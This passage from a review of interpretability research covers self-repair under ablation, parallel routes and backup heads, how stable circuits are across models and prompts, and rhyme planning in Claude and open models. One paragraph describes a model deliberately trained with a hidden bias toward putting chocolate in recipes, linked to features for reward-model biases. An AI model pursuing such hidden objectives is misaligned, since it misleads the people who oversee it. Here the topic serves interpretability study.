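When the researchers replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M with output from other text, the ratio was above 1 on about 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. When they set the output to zero, the ratio was above 1 on all of those tokens. Across many layers, normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication. They also give 30% as the share of *self-repair* due to normalisation, which is a different quantity.

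Individual neurons also contributed to the repair by suppressing the logit less, as the late MLP layers had in Chinchilla. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only $0.3x$. When one Llama-7B head was ablated, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer offset at least 10% of the head's effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons helped on different prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

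### Repair as a by-product

Models never lose a head or a layer in normal use, so a mechanism for surviving such losses seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components, in which case robustness would help during training even if it has no use afterwards.

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but the normalisation results made them doubt it, because that part of the repair follows from the model's arithmetic regardless of what the model has learned. An ablation can also produce internal activity that no real text would, and a model's response to such activity may not reveal much about how it normally works.

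Another possible explanation for backup name movers is the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines a draft of the prediction held in the residual stream. Suppose earlier components signal that a name needs to be copied. The first head able to copy it does so and signals that the copying is done. If a researcher ablates this head, the original signal is still present, and a later head copies the name instead. If this hypothesis is right, a backup name mover is an ordinary name mover that normally comes too late to be needed.

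Two observations support this account. The backup name movers copy names in general text without ablation, and they started copying names in the IOI task when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda also found a head in GPT-2 medium whose direct effect shrank when they added its own output to its input, which is expected if the output included a "done" signal.

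But the hypothesis doesn't fit every head. S-inhibition heads belong to a circuit with several dependent stages, which later layers can't easily repeat. Rushing and Nanda also observe informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. This is relevant to Claude because its best sign of self-repair comes from induction.

### Signs of self-repair in Claude

Kamath and colleagues had to change the keys of roughly 3 to 10% of Claude's attention heads to stop it from completing the "Aunt Sally" sentence by induction. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many to get the same effect. They hypothesize that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start attending to it, but they left a closer study for later.

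The comparison is good evidence that other heads changed where they attended and that this helped Claude keep the answer. Normalisation before the output is unlikely to explain the difference, because it operated in both versions. The test does not show why the other heads changed. They could be backups that are idle until something fails, or ordinary induction heads that attend to "Sally" whenever earlier heads have not supplied the name.

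Identifying the heads that took over and examining them on ordinary text would help decide between these explanations. If those heads often perform induction in the undamaged model, iterative inference would be the better description.

The result also seems to conflict with Rushing and Nanda's remark about induction heads, but they mostly measured direct effects on logits in smaller models, while Kamath and colleagues counted how many heads they had to change on one sentence. Claude's repair also can't be compared with the 70% in Chinchilla, because the measures differ. Claude may have a counterpart to GPT-2's backups, but nobody has identified the components involved or shown that they follow the same rule.

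### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph by Lindsey and colleagues, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote naming a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" features raise the logit of "Austin" both directly and by jointly activating "say Austin" features.

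Some edges in the graph also run from the Dallas features to "Austin" without passing through the Texas features. Claude therefore seems to work out the answer in two steps and, at the same time, use a direct association between the cities.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by inhibiting one group of features at a time. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features mostly unchanged, and Claude named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, Claude no longer answered with a capital.

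In its best test of the Texas step, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt to find the features that represented California. Suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones in the original Dallas prompt made Claude answer "Sacramento". Because the prompt still contained "Dallas", the direct route presumably still favoured "Austin" but was too weak to determine the answer. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, although some required stronger steering.

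The swap shows that the intermediate step can determine the answer. It doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers set the strength of the California features. Inhibiting the Dallas features doesn't isolate either route's contribution either, since both routes start from those features.

The shortcut could also be an artifact of the method, since a cross-layer transcoder can merge several steps into one, and a missing Texas feature could make a two-step route look direct. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph of a similar Dallas prompt in the small open model Gemma-2-2B, which also uses both the Texas step and paths that lead straight from Dallas to Austin. The graphing library that introduced support for Gemma initially used ordinary transcoders, which don't merge layers. If this graph used them too, merging can't explain its shortcut, although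 missing features still could.

Parallel routes to an answer appear even in GPT-2 small. In its indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect the repeated name by different methods. Claude's attribution graphs show a more complex version of this pattern, but the tasks are too different to say that Claude uses the same algorithm.

### Adding 36 and 59

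In the Dallas example, either route could in principle produce the answer on its own, but when Claude adds 36 and 59, each route supplies only part of the answer.

One route estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed a lookup feature for adding such numbers, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other route works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 feed a lookup feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes favour 95.

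The rough route can be imprecise because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. In a simplified example, suppose it adds 3 to the logit of every number from 88 to 97, and the last-digit route adds 3 to every number ending in 5. Then 95 gets 6, and no other number gets more than 3. After the softmax, 95 is about 20 times as likely as the next most likely number ($e^3 \approx 20$). With only the rough route, 95 would tie with nine other numbers, and with only the last-digit route, it would tie with 5, 15, 25 and so on.

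An experiment on a different kind of text shows that the last digit can change while the rest stays the same. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude predicts 1995 as the year of publication, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. The graph includes the same lookup feature for 6 and 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as 9 + 9 = 18 would suggest. Suppressing the original feature had little direct effect on the output but changed the answer through the later features for sums.

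When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph for the answer 95 contained the same features as before, some for the approximate sum and others for its last digit. The number helix in other models may be a smoother description of the same split.

The features for a sum can also support two competing answers. When Claude completes the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", features for 4 + 5 push it toward answering 9. They also feed the computation that uses 9 as an intermediate result. Features for the type of expression help this second route outweigh the first, so Claude answers 27.

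### Why Claude says "basketball"

When Claude is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan promote "basketball" specifically. The word "sport" in the question activates a more general route that promotes naming a sport. This route helps "basketball" beat words that aren't sports but does little to favor it over "tennis".

GPT-2 small may have a similar general route in the IOI task. Wang and colleagues' logit difference would not detect it, because a component that promotes all names raises "Mary" and "John" equally. The attribution graph includes the general route because researchers traced the output itself rather than a comparison between two sports.

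Lindsey and colleagues call parallel mechanisms "the rule, not the exception" because they found several for almost every prompt they examined. Some have opposing effects. In the Michael Batkin example, features that promote a sport compete with features that promote an apology. The choice of published prompts could exaggerate how often such clear cases occur, but it is less likely to explain why the graphs contain several paths.

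### Counting feedforward loops

Lindsey and colleagues compare the Texas paths to a coherent feedforward loop, a pattern the biologist Uri Alon described in living cells. In such a loop, A affects C both directly and through B, and both paths push C in the same direction. Here A is the group of Texas features, B is "say Austin", and C is the output "Austin".

Researchers can also count such patterns automatically. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, lists Circuit-Motifs, a project by Michael J. Kenney that applies network motif analysis to attribution graphs. This method counts small wiring patterns and checks whether they occur more often than in comparable random networks.

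The choice of random network is important because attribution graphs produce feedforward loops easily. Their edges run only forward through the model, so any three nodes that are all connected to one another must form a feedforward loop. They can't form a cycle. If a graph has $n$ nodes in a fixed order and each possible forward edge exists with probability $p$, the expected number of loops is

$$\binom{n}{3}p^3$$

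A randomly wired graph with 50 nodes and a fifth of the possible edges would have about 157 feedforward loops, so finding 150 in an attribution graph of that size and density would be unremarkable. Finding no cycles would also tell us nothing about the model, because the layer order rules them out. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), which applies ideas from network neuroscience to AI models, therefore proposes comparing motif counts with those in random graphs of the same density and layer order.

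Even a count well above this baseline could be an artifact of the tool. Suppose a transcoder splits "Texas" into three features, each of which feeds the later ones and "Austin". These four nodes contain four feedforward loops but may represent only one step of the computation. Counts that ignore edge signs also mix loops whose paths agree with loops whose paths oppose each other. A large number of loops shows that the graph has many shortcuts, but researchers need steering experiments to tell whether those shortcuts are separate mechanisms.

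### What ablation can show

Backups and parallel routes make an ablation harder to interpret, but they do so in different ways:

| Arrangement | Example | Likely result of ablating one part | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup takes over | Name movers in GPT-2 small | Little change | Concluding that the part was unimportant |
| Two routes favour the same answer | Dallas and Austin | A weaker preference, perhaps for the same answer | Concluding that the model doesn't use the ablated route |
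| Each route supplies part of the answer | 36 + 59 | A wrong answer | Concluding that the ablated route computes the whole answer |
| A later part reduces the answer's score | Late MLP layers in Chinchilla | A higher score if researchers ablate the later part | Concluding that the part is harmful overall |

Removing two parts separately and then together helps to distinguish these cases. Let $D(A)$ be how far the answer's logit falls after ablating A. If two routes contribute independently, one would expect

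$$D(A \text{ and } B) \approx D(A) + D(B)$$

If part B takes over when part A fails, removing both lowers the answer's logit by more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. For example, if removing either part alone lowers the logit by 0.2 but removing both lowers it by 2, each must be compensating for the loss of the other. Routes that each supply part of the answer show a different pattern when researchers measure the answer's lead over its best rival. In the simplified addition example, removing either route erases the entire lead of 3, so removing both can't erase any more.

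Normalisation can distort this test, so Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing its scale during an ablation. They also recommend against replacing activations with zeros, because this can greatly change the length of the residual stream, and suggest path patching to limit where an intervention has an effect. The published Dallas tests mainly inhibit single groups of features, so they don't show whether the effects of Claude's two routes simply add up or whether one route grows stronger when the other is weakened.

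Changing a model's answer by intervening on a route doesn't show that the route is the main one, because a minor route can be decisive when the alternative answers are close. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model deliberately trained to add chocolate to recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Most of the support for that answer came from features for ordinary recipe contexts. A weaker route came from features for known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Steering against those features was still enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

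The March 2025 steering experiments held Claude's attention fixed, so their interventions may also have had larger effects than they would in the freely running model. Freezing attention helps measure what a route contributes in the intact model, but it doesn't help predict whether Claude would keep its answer without that route.

Rushing and Nanda think researchers can still find circuits by ablation, because a few components usually matter much more than the rest and will stand out even when the network partly compensates for their removal. Moderately important components are easier to miss. McGrath and colleagues see a particular problem for automated searches that remove one component after another. Each removal changes what the remaining components do, so the search may rank them by their importance in a damaged network rather than the original one.

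## Whether heads keep the same job across tasks and models

Names such as "name mover" suggest that a head has one job, and the diagram of GPT-2 small's IOI circuit suggests that a task has one small circuit. Wang and colleagues tested both ideas mainly on one family of sentences. Other researchers have since varied the model, task and wording, nearly always in open models. They disagree about whether circuits are stable, partly because they measured different things.

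### The same algorithm with different heads

The best evidence for stability comes from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data at different sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks: IOI, greater-than, choosing "he" or "she" to fit a name, and making a verb agree with its subject. At each saved stage of training, they estimated how important each connection was and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

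Individual heads gained and lost roles during training, while performance on the tasks stayed steady. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, head 5.9 stopped boosting the model's prediction of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", and head 11.0 began boosting it more strongly.

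To see whether the IOI algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to compute a share for each of its steps:

$$\frac{\text{effect of the expected types of head}}{\text{effect of all heads that could act on the same target}}$$

| Target | Expected types of head |
|---|---|
| The logits | name movers and copy-suppression heads |
| The name movers | S-inhibition heads |
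| The S-inhibition heads | induction and duplicate-token heads |

The share for the logits stayed above 70%, and the other shares were generally above 50%. No share shifted sharply when heads swapped roles, and the shares were also high in the larger models.

Duplicate-token heads appeared in the larger models' circuits but not in Pythia-160M's. Copy-suppression heads, which work against the correct name in GPT-2 small, helped Pythia predict it. Both names were already likely when these heads acted, and the heads mostly lowered the probability of the name that had occurred twice. Larger models also had larger circuits because more heads took on the same role. The correlation between model size and circuit size was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task.

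The evidence for a stable algorithm is good, but the tests were not very strict. The researchers sorted the heads again at each stage, using categories from GPT-2 small. A head could count towards the last step just by having an above-average induction or duplicate-token score. When the expected types have a 50% share of the effect, other heads account for the other half. The tasks were also easy enough for small models, which may limit how much the algorithms could differ.

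A little evidence covers more than one model family. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined off-by-one addition, in which the examples in a prompt teach a model to add 1 to every sum. The three groups of heads in Gemma-2 9B's circuit also appeared in Llama-2 7B, and results for Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B were mostly similar. One Llama-2 head, 30.3, belonged to two of the groups.

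### Three models, three leading types of head

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models that each use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its 7 billion parameters for any one token. Xu selected heads by where they attend. For example, a head counted as a name mover if it attended from the end of the prompt to "Mary" much more than to "John". Xu then replaced the selected heads' outputs with averages and measured how often the model's most likely token was still right. The changes on IOI, in percentage points, were:

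| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head therefore mattered most in each model. Xu also tested greater-than, continuing sequences such as days of the week, and recalling who lives in which city. No two of the 12 pairs of task and model had both the same leading type and a similar effect size. This overstates the variety, since previous-token heads led in three of OLMoE's four tasks.

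Xu's IOI prompts may be flawed. Xu reports that GPT-2 small cannot do the task and prefers the right name only 57% of the time, but Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%, and Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) got 100% from the unmodified model in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. A stray space may explain the gap. Xu's printed template ends with a space after "to", but GPT-2's tokenizer normally attaches the space to the start of the next word. If the data contained that space, the model had to continue from an unusual token. Xu also made sure that every word was a single token for the other three models, but does not mention doing so for GPT-2.

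The same space could have affected the larger models, although they all preferred the right name on more than 99% of prompts. In OLMoE, the most likely token was not a name on about 41% of prompts. This lowered its accuracy but isn't evidence that it confused Mary with John.

The comparison also depends on the measure. Ablating OLMoE's S-inhibition heads left its accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference between the names from 3.95 to 0.95. So S-inhibition heads had a large effect on either accuracy or logit difference in all three models.

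Xu concludes that Pythia's name movers only reflect an answer computed in earlier layers, since ablating them did no harm. But the same test might have led Xu to dismiss GPT-2 small's name movers too, because of self-repair, in which other heads compensate for ablated ones. When Xu ablated Pythia's name movers and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points, twice the 26-point sum of their separate effects, and the model began to prefer the wrong name. This suggests that the two groups compensate for each other, or that other heads compensate for them.

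Pythia's dependence on previous-token heads is harder to dismiss, because ablating them had no effect on the greater-than task and so didn't simply break the model. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads feed the induction heads, but ablating Pythia's induction heads reduced performance by only one point, so Pythia may use the information from its previous-token heads in another way.

Xu's findings about Pythia are compatible with those of Tigges and colleagues. Name movers may contribute most of the direct effect on the logits even if the model's accuracy depends more on an earlier step. Xu's S-inhibition label is also looser than the original, because it requires only that a head attend to the repeated name, not that it redirect the name movers. Ablating heads with similar attention patterns can have very different effects in models of the same size, but this doesn't establish that the three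 models use three different algorithms.

Chance may also play a part. In an earlier experiment by Xu, six training runs of the same 51-million-parameter model produced different induction heads. Nobody has retrained the three larger models to check whether the leading type of head would stay the same.

### When one head seems to do everything

*Architecture, Not Scale* also compares model families but attributes the difference to how their attention works. On IOI, ablating one head removed at least 80% of the logit difference in each of three Qwen2.5 models, while the Pythia models needed two to five ablations. The gap was wider on repeated random tokens, where the two larger Pythia models needed 22 and 28 ablations and the Qwen models needed two to six.

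Each Qwen ablation removed a set of keys and values that several heads share, which disabled six of a layer's 12 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven of 28 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Pythia's IOI performance depends on fewer individual heads than Qwen's.

In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive set is in layer 0, and it was also decisive for recalling facts such as the capital of France. Ablating it in Qwen2.5-1.5B lowered accuracy on those facts to 1.7%. Because the models need this set both to choose between names and to recall capitals, it probably does some general processing of the input.

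As a control, the paper ablated a random head in a middle layer, which did no harm. Ablating other heads in layer 0 would be a better control. When Xu ablated random sets of five layer-0 heads in OLMo, the model's accuracy at continuing sequences fell by 57.5 points on average, so a large drop from ablating layer-0 heads is weak evidence about any particular head.

Qwen2.5-0.5B gives better evidence of concentration, because its decisive set is in the last layer. Ablating that set changed the logit difference from 0.39 to −0.15. However, the original preference was weak, compared with a logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small. The paper acknowledges that Qwen and Pythia also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods, so the results can't show that shared keys and values cause the difference between them.

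### Circuits that change with the wording

Changing the prompt while keeping the model fixed avoids these confounds. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. They started from the heads that write to the answer, found the signals that made each head attend where it did, and traced those signals back to earlier components. The prompts used 15 wordings and both orders of the names.

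In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two distinct groups according to which name came first, and the exact wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed a larger number of smaller groups according to the wording.

In GPT-2 small, name mover head 9.9 was active for both name orders but received different signals in each. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 uses that mark to locate the name. When the correct name comes first, the mark would point to the wrong name, and 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. The descriptions of these signals come from a language model and are only suggestive, but the difference between the two orders fits what Ge, Kissane and their colleagues found about names after "and".

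The head therefore copies in the same way, but what makes it attend to a name changes. Franco and colleagues found something similar in mGPT, a multilingual model. It used many of the same components for IOI sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals were language-specific.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, used an automatic method that scores the connections between components, and also found that circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M depend on the prompt's wording. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. IOI and greater-than circuits also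 varied by template.

Some variation between circuits is noise. A widely used search method can return a different circuit when run on a fresh sample of the same kind of prompts, and Wu and colleagues developed a more stable method. But random sampling wouldn't make circuits group by template.

This is not only a small-model problem. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on variants of four tasks. For each pair of variants, they asked whether the circuit found on one still reproduced the model's behaviour on the other:

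| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The circuits for repeated sequences always transferred, which supports the view that induction is the most stable of the GPT-2 motifs. IOI circuits transferred in both directions for none of seven pairs in GPT-2 small, one of seven in Llama and two of seven in Qwen.

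The position of the answer can matter as much as the grammar. When Qwen had to recall an object from a list, a circuit found on questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. The change across positions was gradual, and circuits for neighbouring positions shared more connections. Even pairs of circuits that each failed on the other's questions overlapped considerably, with a median Jaccard index of 0.45.

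Other components are less sensitive to the prompt. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that give examples of a task with prompts that describe it in words. On average, the two styles shared 73% of the "lexical task heads" for a task, and these heads produced the same outputs in both. A model may therefore vary less in how it recognises a task than in how it finds the answer in a particular sentence.

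### Several circuits for one task

Even with the same prompts, a search can find more than one circuit. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for standalone circuits, which must do a task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. On IOI, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both always preferred the right name. The circuits shared only 96 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46.

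In 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues reduced these to a chain of three connections that still produced the right name 86.7% of the time. The chain runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output.

Head 10.7 can do the task alone even though it normally lowers the logit of the right name. The chain gives it no information about where to attend, so it probably spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John" about twice as much, leaving "Mary" ahead. If this explanation is right, the three connections rely on a shortcut in the task and don't show how GPT-2 small normally finds the answer.

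In the full model, removing any one of the chain's three connections left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is puzzling because two of the connections belong to head 10.7, and ablating that head together with the other negative name mover raised the logit difference in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The different kinds of ablation may explain the conflict, but the 31% figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

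Chen and colleagues conclude that many circuits for the same task are active at once in normal operation. Their searches show only that many subsets of the model's connections can do the task, which is a weaker claim. The results also depend on the goal of the search. With a method called Edge Pruning, circuits from different runs were much more alike when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible token than when they only had to give the right answer. The least similar pair had a Jaccard index of 0.34 under the first goal and 0.06 under the second. Many circuits can choose correctly between two names without reproducing the model's full behaviour.

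A single circuit can also combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on a mix of addition problems and questions about objects in boxes. The circuit they found recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on boxes, even though the circuit for addition alone failed completely on boxes. A researcher who saw only the 92% and 70% could not tell that the circuit combined two mechanisms. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit is therefore compatible with a separate mechanism for each name order.

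The size of a circuit's components also affects how specific the circuit is to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested whether ablating a task's circuit hurts that task more than ablating the circuits of five other tasks does. It did when the circuits were made of neurons or learned features, by almost 30% of the original accuracy, but not when they were made of whole heads and MLP layers. This supports Ameisen and colleagues' decision to build their graphs from features.

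### A head in Claude with three jobs

Earlier work had described one early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku as part of a mechanism that tracks the width of a line of text. When Luger and colleagues looked at the head on ordinary documents, they found that it has three jobs:

| Text | What the head does |
|---|---|
| Years from 1000 to 1999, which Claude reads as two tokens, such as "1" and "776" | attends from the last three digits to the "1" |
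| Long words split into tokens, such as "interpret" and "ability" | attends from the later part to the earlier part |
| Line breaks | attends from one line break to a previous one, which helps compute the line's width |

The head's queries, keys and outputs each form distinct clusters for the three kinds of text, which suggests that linking the parts of a year and linking the parts of a word are separate jobs, even though they look similar. For years, the features that the head treats most alike are all about years. The three jobs covered most of the examples the researchers looked at. The answer-selection head showed no such clusters.

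Knowing the head's jobs did not let the researchers predict exactly when it would act. When they put different years into the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the features suggested it would link the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999. They don't know why it stops there, and neither the attention patterns nor the QK attributions had revealed the limit.

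A head can do unrelated jobs more easily than a neuron because it can write in many directions, so its output alone can show which job it is doing. A neuron always writes in the same direction and varies only in strength, so other neurons are needed to distinguish its meanings in later layers. Luger and colleagues suggest splitting this head into three simpler heads and checking whether together they reproduce its output, but they haven't done so.

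The researchers chose this head because its jobs were unusually easy to separate, and nobody has counted heads with several jobs in Claude and GPT-2 small by the same method. The discovery therefore doesn't show that production models have more such heads than small models do.

### Small models or narrow prompts

Some GPT-2 findings may be true only of small models. Researchers can test for this by running the same prompts on models of different sizes. Other findings may describe only the prompts that researchers happened to use, in which case they are misleading even about GPT-2 small. Changing the prompts while keeping the model fixed tests for this.

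| Early impression | What later comparisons found | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| A task has one circuit | IOI circuits change with the prompt in GPT-2 small and in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | narrow prompts |
| A head's label describes its whole job | GPT-2 small's 9.9 copies names and letters, and a head in Claude has three jobs | narrow prompts |
| A few heads fill each role | Larger Pythia models use more heads for the same role | small models |
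| Copy-suppression heads work against the right answer in IOI | They help in Pythia, including at about GPT-2 small's size | differences between model families |

Most of the clear failures come from narrow prompts rather than small models. Wang and colleagues would have had the same problem with a larger model, and researchers who use attribution graphs can have it too, because each graph covers a single prompt.

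Differences between models are also easy to misattribute to size. Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small are about the same size, but their IOI circuits respond to different aspects of the prompt. A single difference between GPT-2 small and Claude could come from training data, architecture or chance, so it can't show a trend with scale. A trace of Claude's IOI circuit should cover both name orders, because in GPT-2 small a graph for only one order would have missed half of what head 9.9 responds to.

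## Mechanisms the GPT-2 studies did not show

Researchers build an attribution graph by working backwards from a model's output, so they can find mechanisms they weren't looking for, including ones that checking the model against a list of GPT-2 motifs would miss. Lindsey and colleagues believe they would not have predicted some of their findings, although they didn't write down predictions first.

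Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes, uses many of the same features for different languages, and has attention heads that check whether a statement is correct. The head-by-head studies of GPT-2 describe nothing like this. GPT-2 may be unable to do such tasks, researchers may never have tested it on them, or their tools may have been unable to detect the mechanisms.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

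Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline between the two lines. There, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These features later promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

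The "rabbit" features also influenced the words leading up to the end of the line. In the graph for "like", they promote features for comparisons, which help set up the ending. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude built the line differently so that it could end in "habit".

To find where Claude's planned rhyme affects the last word of the line, researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made Claude end the line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

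The 70% figure measures how often Claude can write towards a word that researchers supply, not how often it plans by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. For the other poems, the transcoder may lack the relevant features, or Claude may sometimes improvise.

### How large a model has to be

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* distinguishes two parts of planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words leading up to the later word.

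The simplest test used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" follows it. Of five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, predicted "an" on more than 80% of the prompts that needed it. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models always predicted "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models fell in between, and multiplying their features for the planned word by five made them predict "an" much more often. They seem to have the planning mechanism, but it is often too weak to override the more common "a".

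Couplets gave weaker results. Near the end of the second line, the larger Qwen models attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme. This is closer to improvisation. Swapping the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. To test backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of each steered line and had the model, still steered, fill it in again. It produced the new rhyme no more often than when it completed the original line, so the earlier words in the steered line had not helped set up the new rhyme.

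Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report planning in all 23 open models they tested, the smallest of which had 1 billion parameters. They changed the rhyme by steering at the last word of the first line. This would also change the rhyme in a model that improvises, because steering changes the sound it has to match. Their better evidence comes from a test in which they removed the first line and had the model fill in the last word of the second. The models chose a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, and second lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at a similar rate. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* kept the steering on during its version of this test, which could have hidden a modest effect of the second line's wording.

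Both studies find that planning gets stronger with size. Claude's use of the newline is a separate matter, and there size is a poor guide. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced a model's activations at the newline with those from a prompt whose first line ended in a different rhyme. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran a similar test on a smaller model. Together with Maar and colleagues' steering at the newline, the results are:

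| Model | Effect of changing the newline on the rhyme | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | strong | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B | little or none | Jacopin |
| Gemma 2 9B | strong | Maar and colleagues |
| Gemma 3, 1B to 12B | little or none | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 3 27B | strong | Ma and Rui; Maar and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | little or none | Ma and Rui |
| Llama 3, 1B to 70B | little or none | Ma and Rui |

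Jacopin replaced the newline's whole state at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, so a missing transcoder feature can't explain the result for that model. The rhyme changed to the new one in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. In a separate steering test on the same model, the word injected at the newline became the *first* word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, while the rhyme stayed the same.

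Finding rhyme information at the newline doesn't show that a model uses it. Ma and Rui could also read the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but changing the newline in those models had almost no effect. The evidence for Claude's plan therefore depends more on the steering tests than on the presence of "rabbit" features.

### Movers inside the plan

In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui traced the rhyme at the newline to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Three of them put at least 95% of their attention on the last word of the first line. Replacing the outputs of all five heads changed the rhyme in 57% of samples. That is about 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's whole state at the layer where doing so worked best. Replacing only the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect. The test used only five pairs of prompts, so these percentages are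 rough.

Other heads retrieve the plan later. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two heads that attend from the second line to the newline and the last word of the first line. In four examples, patching in these heads' outputs from steered runs reproduced 59 to 93% of the steering's effect on the next word. MLP layers then turned the rhyme information into particular words. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small has a similar division of work between heads and MLP layers.

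The role of attention heads in moving information about the rhyme to the end of the line could have been predicted from the GPT-2 motifs. It was harder to predict that the model would have features for a word that isn't in the text yet, or that this word would affect the rest of the line.

GPT-2 small probably lacks a mechanism for planning rhymes because it can't write rhyming couplets. None of these studies tested it on rhyming, but Llama 3.2 1B, a much larger model, produced the expected rhyme in at most 8% of lines when Jacopin gave it couplets. Most GPT-2 studies would have missed a plan anyway because they scored only the next token. The tools were less of an obstacle. Ma and Rui knew from the work on Claude where to look, but they found the newline's role in Gemma by patching, a method the GPT-2 researchers already had.

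### The opposite of "small" in three languages

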